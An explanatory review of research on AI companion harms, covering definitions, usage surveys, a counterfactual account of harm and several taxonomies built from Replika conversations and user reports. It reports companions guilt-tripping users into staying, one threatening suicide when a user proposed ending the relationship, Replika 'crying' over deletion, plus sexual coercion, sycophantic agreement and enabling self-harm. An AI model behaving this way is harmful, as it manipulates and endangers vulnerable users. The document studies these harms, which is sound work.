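# Classifying the harms of AI companions and tracing them to product design

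## What is an AI companion, and when does it count as harming someone?

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for companionship, whether as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or casual company. Some products are built for this purpose. Replika offers friendship or a relationship with a chatbot that users can customise, and Character.AI lets users talk and role-play with fictional characters. Other people find companionship in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All of these run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Many users say they get comfort and good advice from them. Others have become isolated or deluded, and families of some users who killed themselves have sued the companies. Nobody can determine whether a chatbot's design caused any of this without first settling what a companion is and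 what it means for one to harm someone.

### A definition by use

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper, defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, regardless of what its designer intended or whether the person also uses it for practical tasks. The paper borrows an existing description of companionship as a mutually supportive and emotionally enriching bond that gives both sides a lasting sense of care. It requires only that the AI's side of the bond appear this way to the human, so the definition applies whether or not chatbots feel anything.

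*AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026) takes the same position, calling companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". It argues that any sufficiently capable chatbot can draw people into the same kinds of relationship and expose them to the same dangers. Linthicum's six co-authors are from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic. The report grew out of a November 2025 workshop at Stanford that Anthropic co-organised, attended by people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and several research and advocacy groups. Its definition therefore covers the assistants of several companies that took part.

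There is decent evidence that the product label "AI companion" leaves out many people who use chatbots for companionship. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit posts to describe people who create, maintain and try to recover companions inside general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users of general-purpose tools turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to. A Virginia state report, *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), finds no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people use for companionship.

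The narrower definition is still useful. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps and their interfaces, covers only apps marketed as companions, though it acknowledges that people also use ChatGPT as one. That scope is sensible for a study of interfaces, and anyone can check how a company advertises its app. A definition based on use is harder to apply because use comes in degrees. A single complaint to ChatGPT about a boss is hardly a bond, and a year of nightly conversation probably is, but Knox and colleagues do not say where between the two companionship begins.

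### How many people use one

That vagueness shows up in the survey figures. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the advocacy group Common Sense Media and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Less than a year later, in *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 4% use chatbots for companionship, as reported in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

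Age explains only a little of this. The share rises to 7% among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes survey figures for teenagers that are also far below 72%: 16% use chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Robb and Mann showed their respondents a definition that covered chatting about one's day or interests and role-playing with characters from a favourite show, and it included ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions. Teenagers counted as users even if they had tried a companion only once. When the same teenagers described how they use or view these systems, 46% chose "a tool or program", 33% named some social or relational purpose,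 and only 9% named a friend or best friend. Klein's *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (2025) reported that Robb himself wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ChatGPT in general. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) wrote that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

Pew's question may instead undercount people with AI companions, because respondents have to accept the word "companionship". Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce may well choose "emotional support or advice", as 10% of adults did (20% of those under 30). If a companion is defined by use, some of those people have one but would not say so.

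Other surveys fall in between, mostly because of how they word their questions. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's figure. A survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Sony AI cites, found that 42% of high school students say they or someone they know has used AI for companionship, but many students could have been thinking of the same person. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) is harder to explain. In it, 16% of adults said they had ever used AI for companionship. AP-NORC asked about AI and Pew about chatbots,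 so some respondents may have counted voice assistants, but that hardly seems enough to explain a fourfold difference.

The users most relevant to a study of harm are those who return for comfort or company. By Pew's figures, they make up between 4% and 10% of American adults, and a larger share of young people. These figures count kinds of use, so they don't show how many users have formed a bond.

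### Worse off than what?

Maya, an invented user, talks to her AI companion most evenings. One evening she writes that she is leaving to meet friends. The companion answers that it will be miserable without her and begs her to stay a little longer. She stays an hour and arrives late. This happens repeatedly, and after some months she goes out less and feels worse.

The plea, at least, is realistic. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. They found that some companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need the users' care. A sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common this behaviour is, but it does occur in commercial products.

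Has the companion harmed Maya? The fact that she feels worse than she did in spring does not settle it, since she might have felt worse anyway. Knox and colleagues use what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. A counterfactual is what would have happened under some other condition, and on this account a thing harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Knox and colleagues make two such comparisons: with a world that lacks the companion, and with a world in which the companion has a more responsible design. Write W for how well Maya's life goes overall. The companion harms her if

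W(actual companion) < W(no companion), or W(actual companion) < W(better-designed companion).

Being worse off overall than in just one of the two comparison worlds is enough to count as harm. Their definition uses the word "either", which could mean both, but they later write that "establishing harm requires only one viable counterfactual". Because the definition is about being worse off "overall", Maya's gains can offset her own losses. Other people's gains cannot, so a thousand contented users would not cancel the harm to her. The definition also covers harm to people around the user, but not harm to the AI.

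Suppose Maya's life would rate 5 without any companion, 6 with the one that pleads, and 8 with one that replies, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back" (an example from Knox and colleagues). The pleading companion has made her better off than she would be without one, but by the second comparison, with the better companion, it has harmed her. Similarly, a painkiller that relieves a patient's headaches but damages her liver may leave her better off on balance, yet she still has a complaint if the manufacturer could have left out the toxic ingredient.

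Maya's life with a different companion, one that never pleads, rates 6. With a rival product that also coached her through a quarrel with her sister, her life would rate 8. By the same arithmetic as before, the first companion is harmful. Yet Knox and colleagues say that failing to benefit someone is not harm, because the same failure might also occur in the counterfactual world. That reasoning holds if the counterfactual world has no companion, since nobody coaches Maya there either, but not if it has a companion that is better because it supplies the missing benefit. Read literally, the second comparison would classify every product that anyone could improve as harmful, even if its only fault was failing to provide a benefit.

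Both statements can stand if we use a second, narrower comparison. We keep the rest of the product the same, remove or replace the suspect feature, and check whether the user does better. Taking out the pleading makes Maya better off, so the pleading harms her. The companion without a coaching function has no such feature to remove, so it only fails to provide a benefit. Knox and colleagues do not state this rule, but it fits their practice of analysing one trait at a time against what they call realistic alternatives. Some cases remain hard to classify, such as a companion that never suggests ending the relationship. Knox and colleagues treat the lack of natural endings as a potentially harmful trait, but a critic could fairly call it an omission.

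The first comparison is ambiguous because Maya could have done several things without the companion. She might have phoned a friend, scrolled through social media or sat alone, and whether the companion harmed her depends on which. With a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the comparison could remove either the whole assistant or only the companionship. The first comparison suits Maya or a parent, who wants to know whether she would be better off without the companion, while the second suits a designer or regulator, who wants to know whether a change to the product would leave her better off. A finding of net benefit does not answer the designer's or regulator's question.

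### The parts of a causal claim

Several things in Maya's story need separate names. The plea on a given evening is a behaviour, something the system says or does in a conversation. Its standing tendency to respond to separation this way is a trait. Maya's lower well-being is the outcome. A causal graph sets out how someone thinks these connect, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops:

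training that rewards long sessions → anxious trait → pleading at goodbye → longer sessions → fewer evenings with friends → lower well-being

Each arrow is a claim that could be false. Maya might stay the extra hour and still see her friends just as often, or she might find the pleading so tiresome that she logs off sooner. Drawing the graph doesn't prove any of these claims, but it shows what a study would have to check. Knox and colleagues present their own graph as a set of hypotheses. The graph can't contain loops, even though loneliness may lead to more use, which may deepen loneliness. Researchers handle this by dating the variables, so that loneliness in March affects use in April, which affects loneliness in May.

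A mediator is an intermediate step through which a cause has its effect. For Maya, that step is fewer evenings with friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes a similar step, less human interaction, to explain a link between sustained companion use and lower well-being. A moderator changes the size of an effect, as Maya's living situation might. An hour with the companion might do her little harm if she shared a flat with two close friends, but if she lived alone in a new city, it might replace the only company she had that week.

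A confounder affects both companion use and the outcome, so it can make one look like the cause of the other. Loneliness that predates companion use is the obvious example. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 54% of daily AI users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The report offers two explanations, that lonely or unhappy children seek support from AI and that overreliance on AI displaces healthy ways of coping. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between them. The survey also covers all kinds of AI use, including homework.

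### What users say they gain

The same caution applies to reported benefits. Among companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after an interaction, 16% said they feel worse, and 59% agreed that AI gives them the support they need. In the survey by Robb and Mann, 39% of teenage users had used in real life social skills they practised with a companion, most often ways of starting a conversation. Knox and colleagues add that companions may help people who face stigma or cannot get mental health care, and may let users rehearse difficult conversations.

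These reports deserve weight, and they are one reason Linthicum and co-authors treat the net effect of companions as an open question. But a person who says she feels better after a chat is comparing herself with how she felt before it. Maya could truthfully report feeling better after every conversation in a year that left her with fewer friends. Whether the companion harmed or helped her depends on how her life would have gone without it. Experiments that measure loneliness are attempts to make this comparison.

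### Why sort harms at all

The claim that AI companions harm people is too vague to test, but we can test whether pleading at goodbye lengthens sessions, and we can test each later arrow in Maya's graph. Existing classifications cover different points along that chain. Some sort the things a chatbot says, some the signs and injuries that appear in the user, and some the lasting traits of the product. If one team counts pleas and another counts distressed users, their results aren't comparable, even if both call them a rate of harm. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider emotional reliance, which is turning to an AI for comfort or help in managing feelings, harmful in itself. They call it overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Even then, they record relational harm, the adverse consequences that arise within or through the relationship, separately.

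This matters to developers because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, most safety tests of language models score one reply at a time, for instance by checking whether a model refuses to give instructions for self-harm. A single "don't go yet" would pass almost any such test, but the same line every evening for three months could be harmful, and testers will catch it only if they have decided beforehand to look for it across conversations. The Carnegie Mellon researchers whom Lindahl describes are exploring a way to do this without exposing real people to harm. They have a language model play the user over many exchanges and watch how the chatbot responds as the relationship develops.

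## What harmful things do companions say and do?

To catch lines like "don't go yet", testers need a list of things a companion might say that could hurt someone. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built one from 35,390 excerpts of conversations between Replika and 10,149 users. They sorted harmful behaviour into six categories and 13 finer types, and separately into four roles a companion can play when something harmful happens.

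### From screenshots to categories

Replika users often post screenshots of their chats on the Reddit forum r/replika. Zhang and colleagues downloaded the forum's public posts from March 2017 to March 2023 and used software to read the text in the images. The software identified who wrote each message by its position, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. An excerpt typically contains several exchanges, and the researchers kept the user's accompanying post for context.

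They began with a list based on general classifications of AI harm, which deal mostly with outcomes such as financial loss. Two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts and found that it had no categories for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. So they rewrote it around behaviours, borrowing terms from research on human relationships. The two then coded another 400 excerpts separately. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was above 0.67 for every category, which is acceptable. They divided a further 1,200 excerpts between them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the remaining 33,390. GPT-4o's kappa with the researchers was 0.66 on the 2,000 excerpts they had coded.

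Zhang and colleagues counted an excerpt as harmful on either of two grounds. They called it actual harm if the user reported harm or reacted with sadness, anger or fear, and potential harm if the companion's behaviour was of a kind that could lead to harm. Neither establishes that the user was worse off than they would otherwise have been. An angry reply to an insult, for example, is good evidence that the user was upset at the time, but not that their life is worse as a result.

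In all, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) counted as harmful. The table gives each type's share of the harmful cases, with examples in paraphrase.

| Category | Type | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence (34.3%) | Sexual misconduct (16.3%) | Unwanted advances, sexual talk involving minors, making light of unethical sexual practices | Replika forces a kiss in role-play; the user says stop, and it asks whether it should |
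| | Antisocial behaviour (10%) | Acting out, encouraging or making light of crime, cruelty to animals or mass violence | Replika suggests robbing a bank for fun |
| | Physical aggression (8%) | Acting out, encouraging or making light of physical harm | A user asks about hitting their brother with a belt, and Replika is fine with it |
| Relational transgression (25.9%) | Disregard (13.2%) | Ignoring or dismissing the user's feelings or needs | A user says their daughter was bullied, and Replika remarks that it is Monday |
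| | Control (6.2%) | Coercing the user or openly claiming dominance | Replika tells a user to leave work early to spend time with it |
| | Manipulation (3.5%) | Influencing the user covertly, through guilt, deception or sales pressure | Replika asks for a necklace that the user can't afford |
| | Infidelity (3%) | Showing romantic or sexual interest in someone else | Replika admits to a crush |
| Misinformation (18.7%) | (no finer types) | False or misleading claims about the world or about itself | Replika thinks the French Open is a golf tournament |
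| Verbal abuse and hate (9.4%) | Verbal abuse (6.4%) | Insulting, scolding or humiliating someone | Replika calls the user a failure |
| | Biased opinion (3%) | Prejudice about gender, race, religion or politics | Replika calls for killing minorities |
| Substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%) | Substance abuse (4.5%) | Acting out, encouraging or making light of drug use, heavy drinking or smoking | Replika offers cannabis on a date |
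| | Self-harm and suicide (2.9%) | Supporting or worsening intentional self-injury | A user says they plan to die, and Replika wishes them well |
| Privacy violations (4.1%) | (no finer types) | Spying on the user, or implying it | Replika says it once hid a camera in someone's house |

The percentages are out of 10,314 cases, slightly fewer than the total in the paper's text. They add up to 100%, so each case apparently received one label, even though the types overlap. A call to kill minorities was classed as biased opinion, but it would fit antisocial behaviour just as well. Some categories also combine very different cases. Misinformation covers both the slip about tennis and Replika's claim that it no longer feels like an AI, which matters far more to someone forming a bond with it. The privacy category includes reports that Replika seemed to know users' nicknames or what they were wearing.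 That is unsettling, but a chatbot can guess or make up such details without access to any data.

### Breaking the rules of a relationship

Misinformation, bias and privacy problems occur in all sorts of AI systems. General classifications lacked a category for relational transgression, which Zhang and colleagues define as behaviour that breaks the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship. The same sentence can therefore be harmless from one system and hurtful from another. A remark about Monday in reply to a message about a bullied child would be an error from a search tool. But Replika presents itself as a caring listener, and the user in the table who got that reply was furious.

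Disregard, the largest of the four types, makes up about half of the category. Some of it looks like a weak language model losing track of the conversation, but not all of it does. When one user wrote that they wanted to talk about their feelings, Replika answered that it would rather not. A better model would probably lose track less often, but it could still be dismissive.

Control is overt pressure, whereas manipulation is covert. Control includes commands and statements such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me". Zhang and colleagues count emotional blackmail, gaslighting (distorting reality so that users doubt their own perceptions), jealousy when users mention human relationships, and nudges to buy outfits or a subscription as manipulation. The distinction is not very firm. Telling someone to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me" is labelled control,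 yet it sounds more clingy than coercive. Maya's companion uses guilt when it says it will be miserable if she goes out, so its plea probably belongs under manipulation. But it also openly begs her to stay, so another coder could reasonably choose control.

Whether a companion's behavior counts as infidelity depends most on what the relationship is. A friend can have a crush on someone else without breaking any rule of the friendship. One user who had a romantic relationship with Replika posted that it had cheated and enjoyed it, after it described sex with others as "worth it!" The user felt hurt and betrayed, even though the cheating was fictional.

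These behaviours have appeared in more than one product and continued after 2022. Chen and Hiniker interviewed young adults who used several companions. Some described possessive or coercive statements, unwanted sexual advances and attempts to bait them into arguments. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. *CompanionSafe*, a 2026 safety test, has separate categories for control, manipulation and infidelity.

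Zhang and colleagues suspect that such behaviour can damage a person's other relationships and their ability to form and keep them. They call both outcomes relational harm, a narrower use of the term than that of Nguyen and colleagues. They suggest that people could lose this ability because the companion abuses them or because it constantly agrees with them, which could leave them with less practice at listening, seeing another point of view and settling a quarrel. Some users in the data hid an AI partner from a human one, but the study did not follow anyone to see whether their relationships suffered, so both suggested causes are hypotheses.

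### Who starts it, and who takes part

The scheme covers constant agreement in its second half rather than as one of the 13 types. That half defines four roles, based on who introduced the harmful subject and whether the companion took part directly or only encouraged it.

| | Companion takes part directly | Companion encourages or allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion starts it** | Perpetrator | Instigator |
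| **User starts it** | Facilitator | Enabler |

In cases of self-harm, a companion is a perpetrator if it acts out hurting itself in a role-play without any prompting. Replika did this, and it disturbed users. A companion is an instigator if it brings up self-harm and presents it as attractive, since any act would be the user's. If the user first says they want to hurt themselves, a companion that offers to help or joins in through role-play is a facilitator, and one that cheers the user on, jokes about it or fails to object is an enabler. In one excerpt, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and Replika responded with enthusiasm.

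All four conversations could be labeled self-harm and suicide, but they need different fixes. When the companion starts the harmful exchange, the problem is what the model produces unprompted. Zhang and colleagues recommend auditing the training data and moderating the output. Some Replika users suspected that it had learned its aggression from other users' chats, which an audit could check. When the user starts the exchange, cleaner training data may not help much, because the companion's words can be harmless on their own. "I'll support you" is a kind reply to someone planning a run but dangerous if the person is planning to stop eating. A safeguard has to check the user's message as well as the reply, and the companion has to be able to disagree.

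*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) suggests that companions' habit of agreeing with users is now a serious problem. Juneja and Lomidze had a language model play nine high-risk users, including people with depression or an eating disorder, in conversations with Replika. They judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. Few of the harmful replies were hostile. About 91% of all replies supported or mirrored what the simulated user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. When the simulated user announced a plan to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. No replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 62.5% were harmful in two scenarios about eating disorders. The number of replies per scenario was small, but the pattern fits a company that built safeguards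 for the most obvious danger without changing its product's general habit of agreeing. Character.AI did worse overall, with 35.7% of replies harmful. The conversations were designed to provoke harmful replies, so these are not rates for ordinary users.

If a company made its companion warmer to reduce insults and threats, the companion would act as a perpetrator less often but might act as an enabler more often.

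Zhang and colleagues also use the roles to assign responsibility. They place most of it on the AI when it is a perpetrator, and say its developers should therefore be held to account. They point to design choices when the AI is an instigator, and to the company's failure to provide safeguards when it is a facilitator or enabler. In practice the company bears all of this responsibility, since a chatbot can't pay damages or redesign itself. The roles are more useful for working out what the company should have done. It would help to know how common each role is, but the paper gives shares only for the behaviours.

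### How far to trust the numbers

The excerpts are good evidence that Replika did all of these things to real users, but the percentages are much less reliable. Even the rarest type has more than 300 cases, which is enough to justify testing for it.

The 29.3% comes from conversations that users chose to post, so it should not be read as the share of all Replika conversations that are harmful. People post what is funny, shocking or touching, and nobody knows how many uneventful chats they left out. Some types of harm may instead be undercounted, because a user in real distress may not post at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, makes the same objection about prevalence, and adds that the excerpts do not show that talking to the chatbot caused any later self-harm.

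Some users were also trying to get a bad reply. In one popular challenge on r/replika, people gave their companion a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, and some reported that it acted out killing animals or people. Such posts probably inflate the figure for antisocial behaviour. They also make it harder to assign the four roles, which depend on who started the harmful behaviour. Users choose where a screenshot begins, so a companion that looks like a perpetrator may have been responding to a provocation that the screenshot leaves out.

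GPT-4o's coding adds a further error. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 randomly sampled excerpts, or 22.7%. At that rate, the full set should contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts, not 10,371. The gap is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o probably flagged many excerpts that people would have judged harmless. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) found a similar tendency when it tested 20 models on 2,123 newer Replika conversations. GPT-4o was the most accurate, yet it wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless conversations. These were hard cases, which other models had already marked as suspicious. Manipulation was the hardest category, and even the best model was wrong at least a quarter of the time when it applied that label. The 3.5% for manipulation, which includes pleas like the one Maya hears, is therefore one of the least reliable numbers in the table.

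The last limit is the age of Zhang and colleagues' data, which cover one product and stop in March 2023. The conversations that Ren and colleagues collected run to January 2026, and about 48% of their final set is sexual, compared with 16.3% of the harmful cases in the older data. The two figures can't show whether Replika has improved or got worse, because Ren and colleagues also counted sexual conversations that the user enjoyed and left out disregard, infidelity and misinformation.

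### Soulmates, coaches and signs of addiction

If a companion's crush is a betrayal only when the companion is the user's romantic partner, then the part it plays in the user's life matters. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which parts are common and whether some are associated with signs of addiction. They also call these parts "roles", but use the word for roles such as friend or coach, not perpetrator or enabler.

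The team, mostly from Nokia Bell Labs, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums up to October 2025. More than 60% came from r/replika. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, found 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a user and a companion in the posts. For each one, it completed a sentence of the form "AI is like a … because …". Software grouped similar reasons, and the researchers merged the groups into ten roles. Friend (36%) and romantic partner (31%) were the most common, followed by coach (13%). Guardian, therapist and artist had about 5% each. Twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker each had less than 2%.

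Llama then labelled exchanges for the six signs of behavioural addiction in the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for more over time, distress on stopping, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Its labels matched those of human annotators 80% of the time on a sample of 40 exchanges.

Preoccupation ("temperament modification" in the paper) appeared in 32% of exchanges with a soulmate and 29% of those with a romantic partner. Conflict with the rest of life ("life disruption") was most common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). The coach result is surprising because users also credited coaches with practical help and personal growth.

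The link between AI coaches and disrupted lives may not be causal. Someone whose work or marriage is already in trouble has more reason to want a coach, so the disruption may have come first. People who write about a coach also tend to write about their goals and jobs, which makes any disruption more likely to appear in the post. The soulmate result has a similar weakness, because Llama inferred both the role and the sign from the same few sentences, and a person who describes a chatbot as a soulmate has more or less said that it fills their thoughts. The soulmate group is also small, at roughly 145 exchanges.

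Agarwal and colleagues report that the link between roles and signs is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00019). But their test assumes that every observation is independent, and one post could supply several exchanges, while one exchange could contain several signs. Even if the link is real, it does not show whether the roles or the signs came first. The researchers call for studies that follow users over time.

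"Signs of addiction" is also a strong term for some of what Llama counted. The most common sign, found in 38% of exchanges with romantic partners, was using the companion to change one's mood. Its definition included seeking comfort or stress relief, which is emotional reliance but not overreliance. The researchers counted two signs of addiction, mood change and preoccupation, in an example where a user sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work.

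Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators set stricter requirements for high-risk roles, such as romantic companions. Their own figures make that example debatable, because damage to work, relationships or personal goals, the sign closest to an actual injury, was most common among people whose companion was a coach.

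## How is harm recognised in what users say and report?

The same message from a companion can amuse one user and upset another, so a list of harmful messages cannot identify who was hurt. Some researchers have therefore studied what users say in forum posts, survey answers, and messages to their companions. These sources can also show how much someone has come to depend on a companion, even when none of the companion's messages would look harmful on its own.

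### Feeling responsible for a chatbot

Early studies of Replika reported mostly benefits, such as comfort and relief from loneliness. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) examined how Replika helps or fails people who are struggling. The researchers searched the forum r/replika for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicidal", and analysed 582 posts about mental health that 500 users wrote between June 2017 and April 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts described both.

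The researchers' main finding was a pattern they call emotional dependence, an excessive attachment in which people keep using Replika even though it distresses them. They took the term from research on human couples because many users considered the chatbot's point of view and tried to meet its needs, which people don't do with social media or slot machines. One user felt guilty because they imagined their Replika sitting by her phone, waiting for them. Another felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. A third told Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

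Replika told users that it missed them when they were away, and sometimes that it was anxious, depressed or suicidal. Some users felt valued because it seemed to need them, and both that feeling and guilt gave them reasons to come back. Maya responds in the same way when she stays an extra hour because her companion says it will be miserable. A questionnaire about cravings and lost sleep would not detect her motive.

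The posts show that this happens, but not how often. A search for words like "suicidal" will find distressed people, so the 218 and 144 posts are weak evidence about the average user. Most posts also described a single moment, so Laestadius and colleagues could not trace how dependence developed. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they tried Replika, and some said it had improved their social skills. In Scientific American, Laestadius pointed to the risk of having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day. The posts predate ChatGPT, and today's models can provide that validation far more fluently than the Replika of 2021.

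### From behaviour to impact, by way of context

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, tried to explain why similar chatbot behaviour affects people differently. In 2024 they surveyed 283 people, nearly all recruited because they had lived with mental health problems and had had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. Participants described incidents, including what the chatbot did, how it affected them, and what else was going on at the time. The researchers sorted 290 of these incidents into 19 behaviours, 21 impacts and 15 contexts.

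| Part | Group | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| AI behaviour (19) | Harmful or inappropriate content | Harmful suggestions; inappropriate content; irrelevant or incomplete information; misinformation; bias; erasure of people's experiences; stereotyping |
| | Manipulation and control | Persuasion that makes users doubt themselves; excessive agreement; overconfidence |
| | Violations of trust and safety | Inconsistency; refusal to help; access to private information |
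| | Inappropriate delivery | Disrespect; emotional insensitivity; too much negativity; too much positivity; machine-like replies; human-like replies |
| Psychological impact (21) | Relationship with AI | Over-reliance; emotional attachment; choosing AI over people; loss of trust in AI; withdrawal from technology |
| | User behaviour | Friction with other people; stronger false beliefs; social withdrawal; physiological harm |
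| | Negative emotions | Reminders of past trauma; disappointed expectations; regret; distress; feeling unsupported |
| | Identity | Loss of individuality; negative self-perception; existential crisis; loss of agency |
| | Psychological safety | Sense of intrusion; feeling discriminated against |
| | Mental health | Worsening of an existing condition |
| User context (15) | Individual | Identity; income; personal history; relationships; past experience with AI |
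| | Psychological | Current state; mental health condition; expectations; personality; autonomy |
| | Use | Personal advice; mental health advice; information; companionship; surroundings |

Chandra and colleagues wrote four fictional vignettes that merge details from several responses to show how the three parts combine. In one, Leah is alone at midnight after a day of work and classes. She has struggled for months with stress and her body image, and asks a chatbot how to feel more in control. It suggests that she restrict her diet "to regain discipline" or exercise intensely for a few hours. The behaviour is a harmful suggestion. The context includes her exhaustion, her history with her body, her surroundings and her wish for mental health advice. The researchers label the impact physiological harm.

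That label doesn't fit the story very well. Leah's chest tightens and she puts the phone down feeling lonelier, but she never follows the advice. One survey participant, who had an eating disorder, did follow diet plans from a chatbot and harmed themselves as a result.

Chandra and colleagues compare Leah with John, who has ADHD and wants to calm down after an argument with his sister. A chatbot tells him to express his anger more directly. He dismisses the idea and decides to be wary of using chatbots for emotional support. The researchers present the two cases as the same chatbot behaviour with different impacts, and attribute the difference to context. But John and Leah received different advice, and telling someone with body-image problems to eat less is more dangerous than telling someone to express anger more directly. A fairer comparison would give both of them the diet advice. It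 is also odd to count John's loss of trust as a harm, since the chatbot had just given him bad advice.

Two other vignettes show the reverse pattern, in which different behaviours lead to the same impact, a lost sense of individuality. Raj, who has schizophrenia, asks about noises he keeps hearing, and a chatbot persuades him to doubt his own senses. Jane, who is recovering from alcohol dependence, asks for help with a craving. The chatbot twice tells her to contact a professional or a support line, and she ends up feeling like "just another 'case'". The replies to Jane would score full marks on many safety tests, so a scheme that records the harm a refusal can cause is useful.

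The survey provides less evidence about companions, because ChatGPT accounted for 70.3% of the incidents and Character.AI and Replika together for 8.3%. Over half of the incidents began with someone looking for advice. Since nearly everyone had to report a bad experience to take part, the survey can't measure how common such experiences are.

Asking participants to describe the last time a chatbot affected them badly also favours sudden harms. In 83.1% of incidents, they felt the effect immediately. Someone like Maya, who gradually sees less of her friends, may have no single incident to report. When people do remember one, they judge for themselves that the chatbot caused what followed. Their accounts are good evidence of distress during a conversation, but much weaker evidence of what caused a depression that lasted for months.

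### When reliance becomes overreliance

Chandra and colleagues list overreliance as an impact, alongside distress and social withdrawal. Nguyen and colleagues, whose team shares a member with theirs, list overreliance and harm separately in their Taxonomy of Relational Risks.

For factual advice, the line between reliance and overreliance is fairly clear. A doctor relies too much on a diagnostic program if she accepts its answer when it is wrong. But comfort can't be wrong in the same way, and a test based on intensity would need a limit, such as a number of evenings a week. Nguyen and colleagues instead look for signs that the reliance is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

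If Maya talks to her companion every night after work because it calms her down, that is emotional reliance. The reliance would be compulsive if she kept trying to stop and couldn't, exclusive if she no longer took her troubles to anyone else, and autonomy-reducing if she let the companion decide whether she should forgive her sister. She might spend an hour a night on it in all four cases, so time spent may not distinguish them.

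To turn this into a list, the team searched for research on how people come to depend on chatbots, screened 417 papers, kept 44, and extracted 14 behaviours that a reader could observe in a conversation. The table shows how many user messages and how many conversation transcripts contained each behaviour. The last column gives the best score any language model achieved at detecting it, where 1 is perfect.

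| Behaviour | What the user does | Messages | Transcripts (of 114) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the AI as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | Discloses feelings, health, work, money or relationships | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Parasocial trust | Treats its personal advice as credible | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort, relief or closeness | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
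| Emotional deference | Lets it judge their feelings or make important personal decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Emotional contagion | Visibly takes on a mood from its words | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Role distress | Is upset when it drops its expected persona | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Exclusivity | Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
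| No need for others | Has less wish to seek human company | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Feeling less alone | Says it fills a gap in human contact | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Compulsive return | Can't cut down, or keeps coming back after trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

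### The list of harms

To identify harms, Nguyen and colleagues ran a separate search on what goes wrong in friendships, romances, therapy and other relationships, including those with AI. They left out parenting and work. They drew 35 harms from 69 papers, at three levels: the individual, a particular relationship, and the person's wider social life. The numbers in this table are counts of transcripts.

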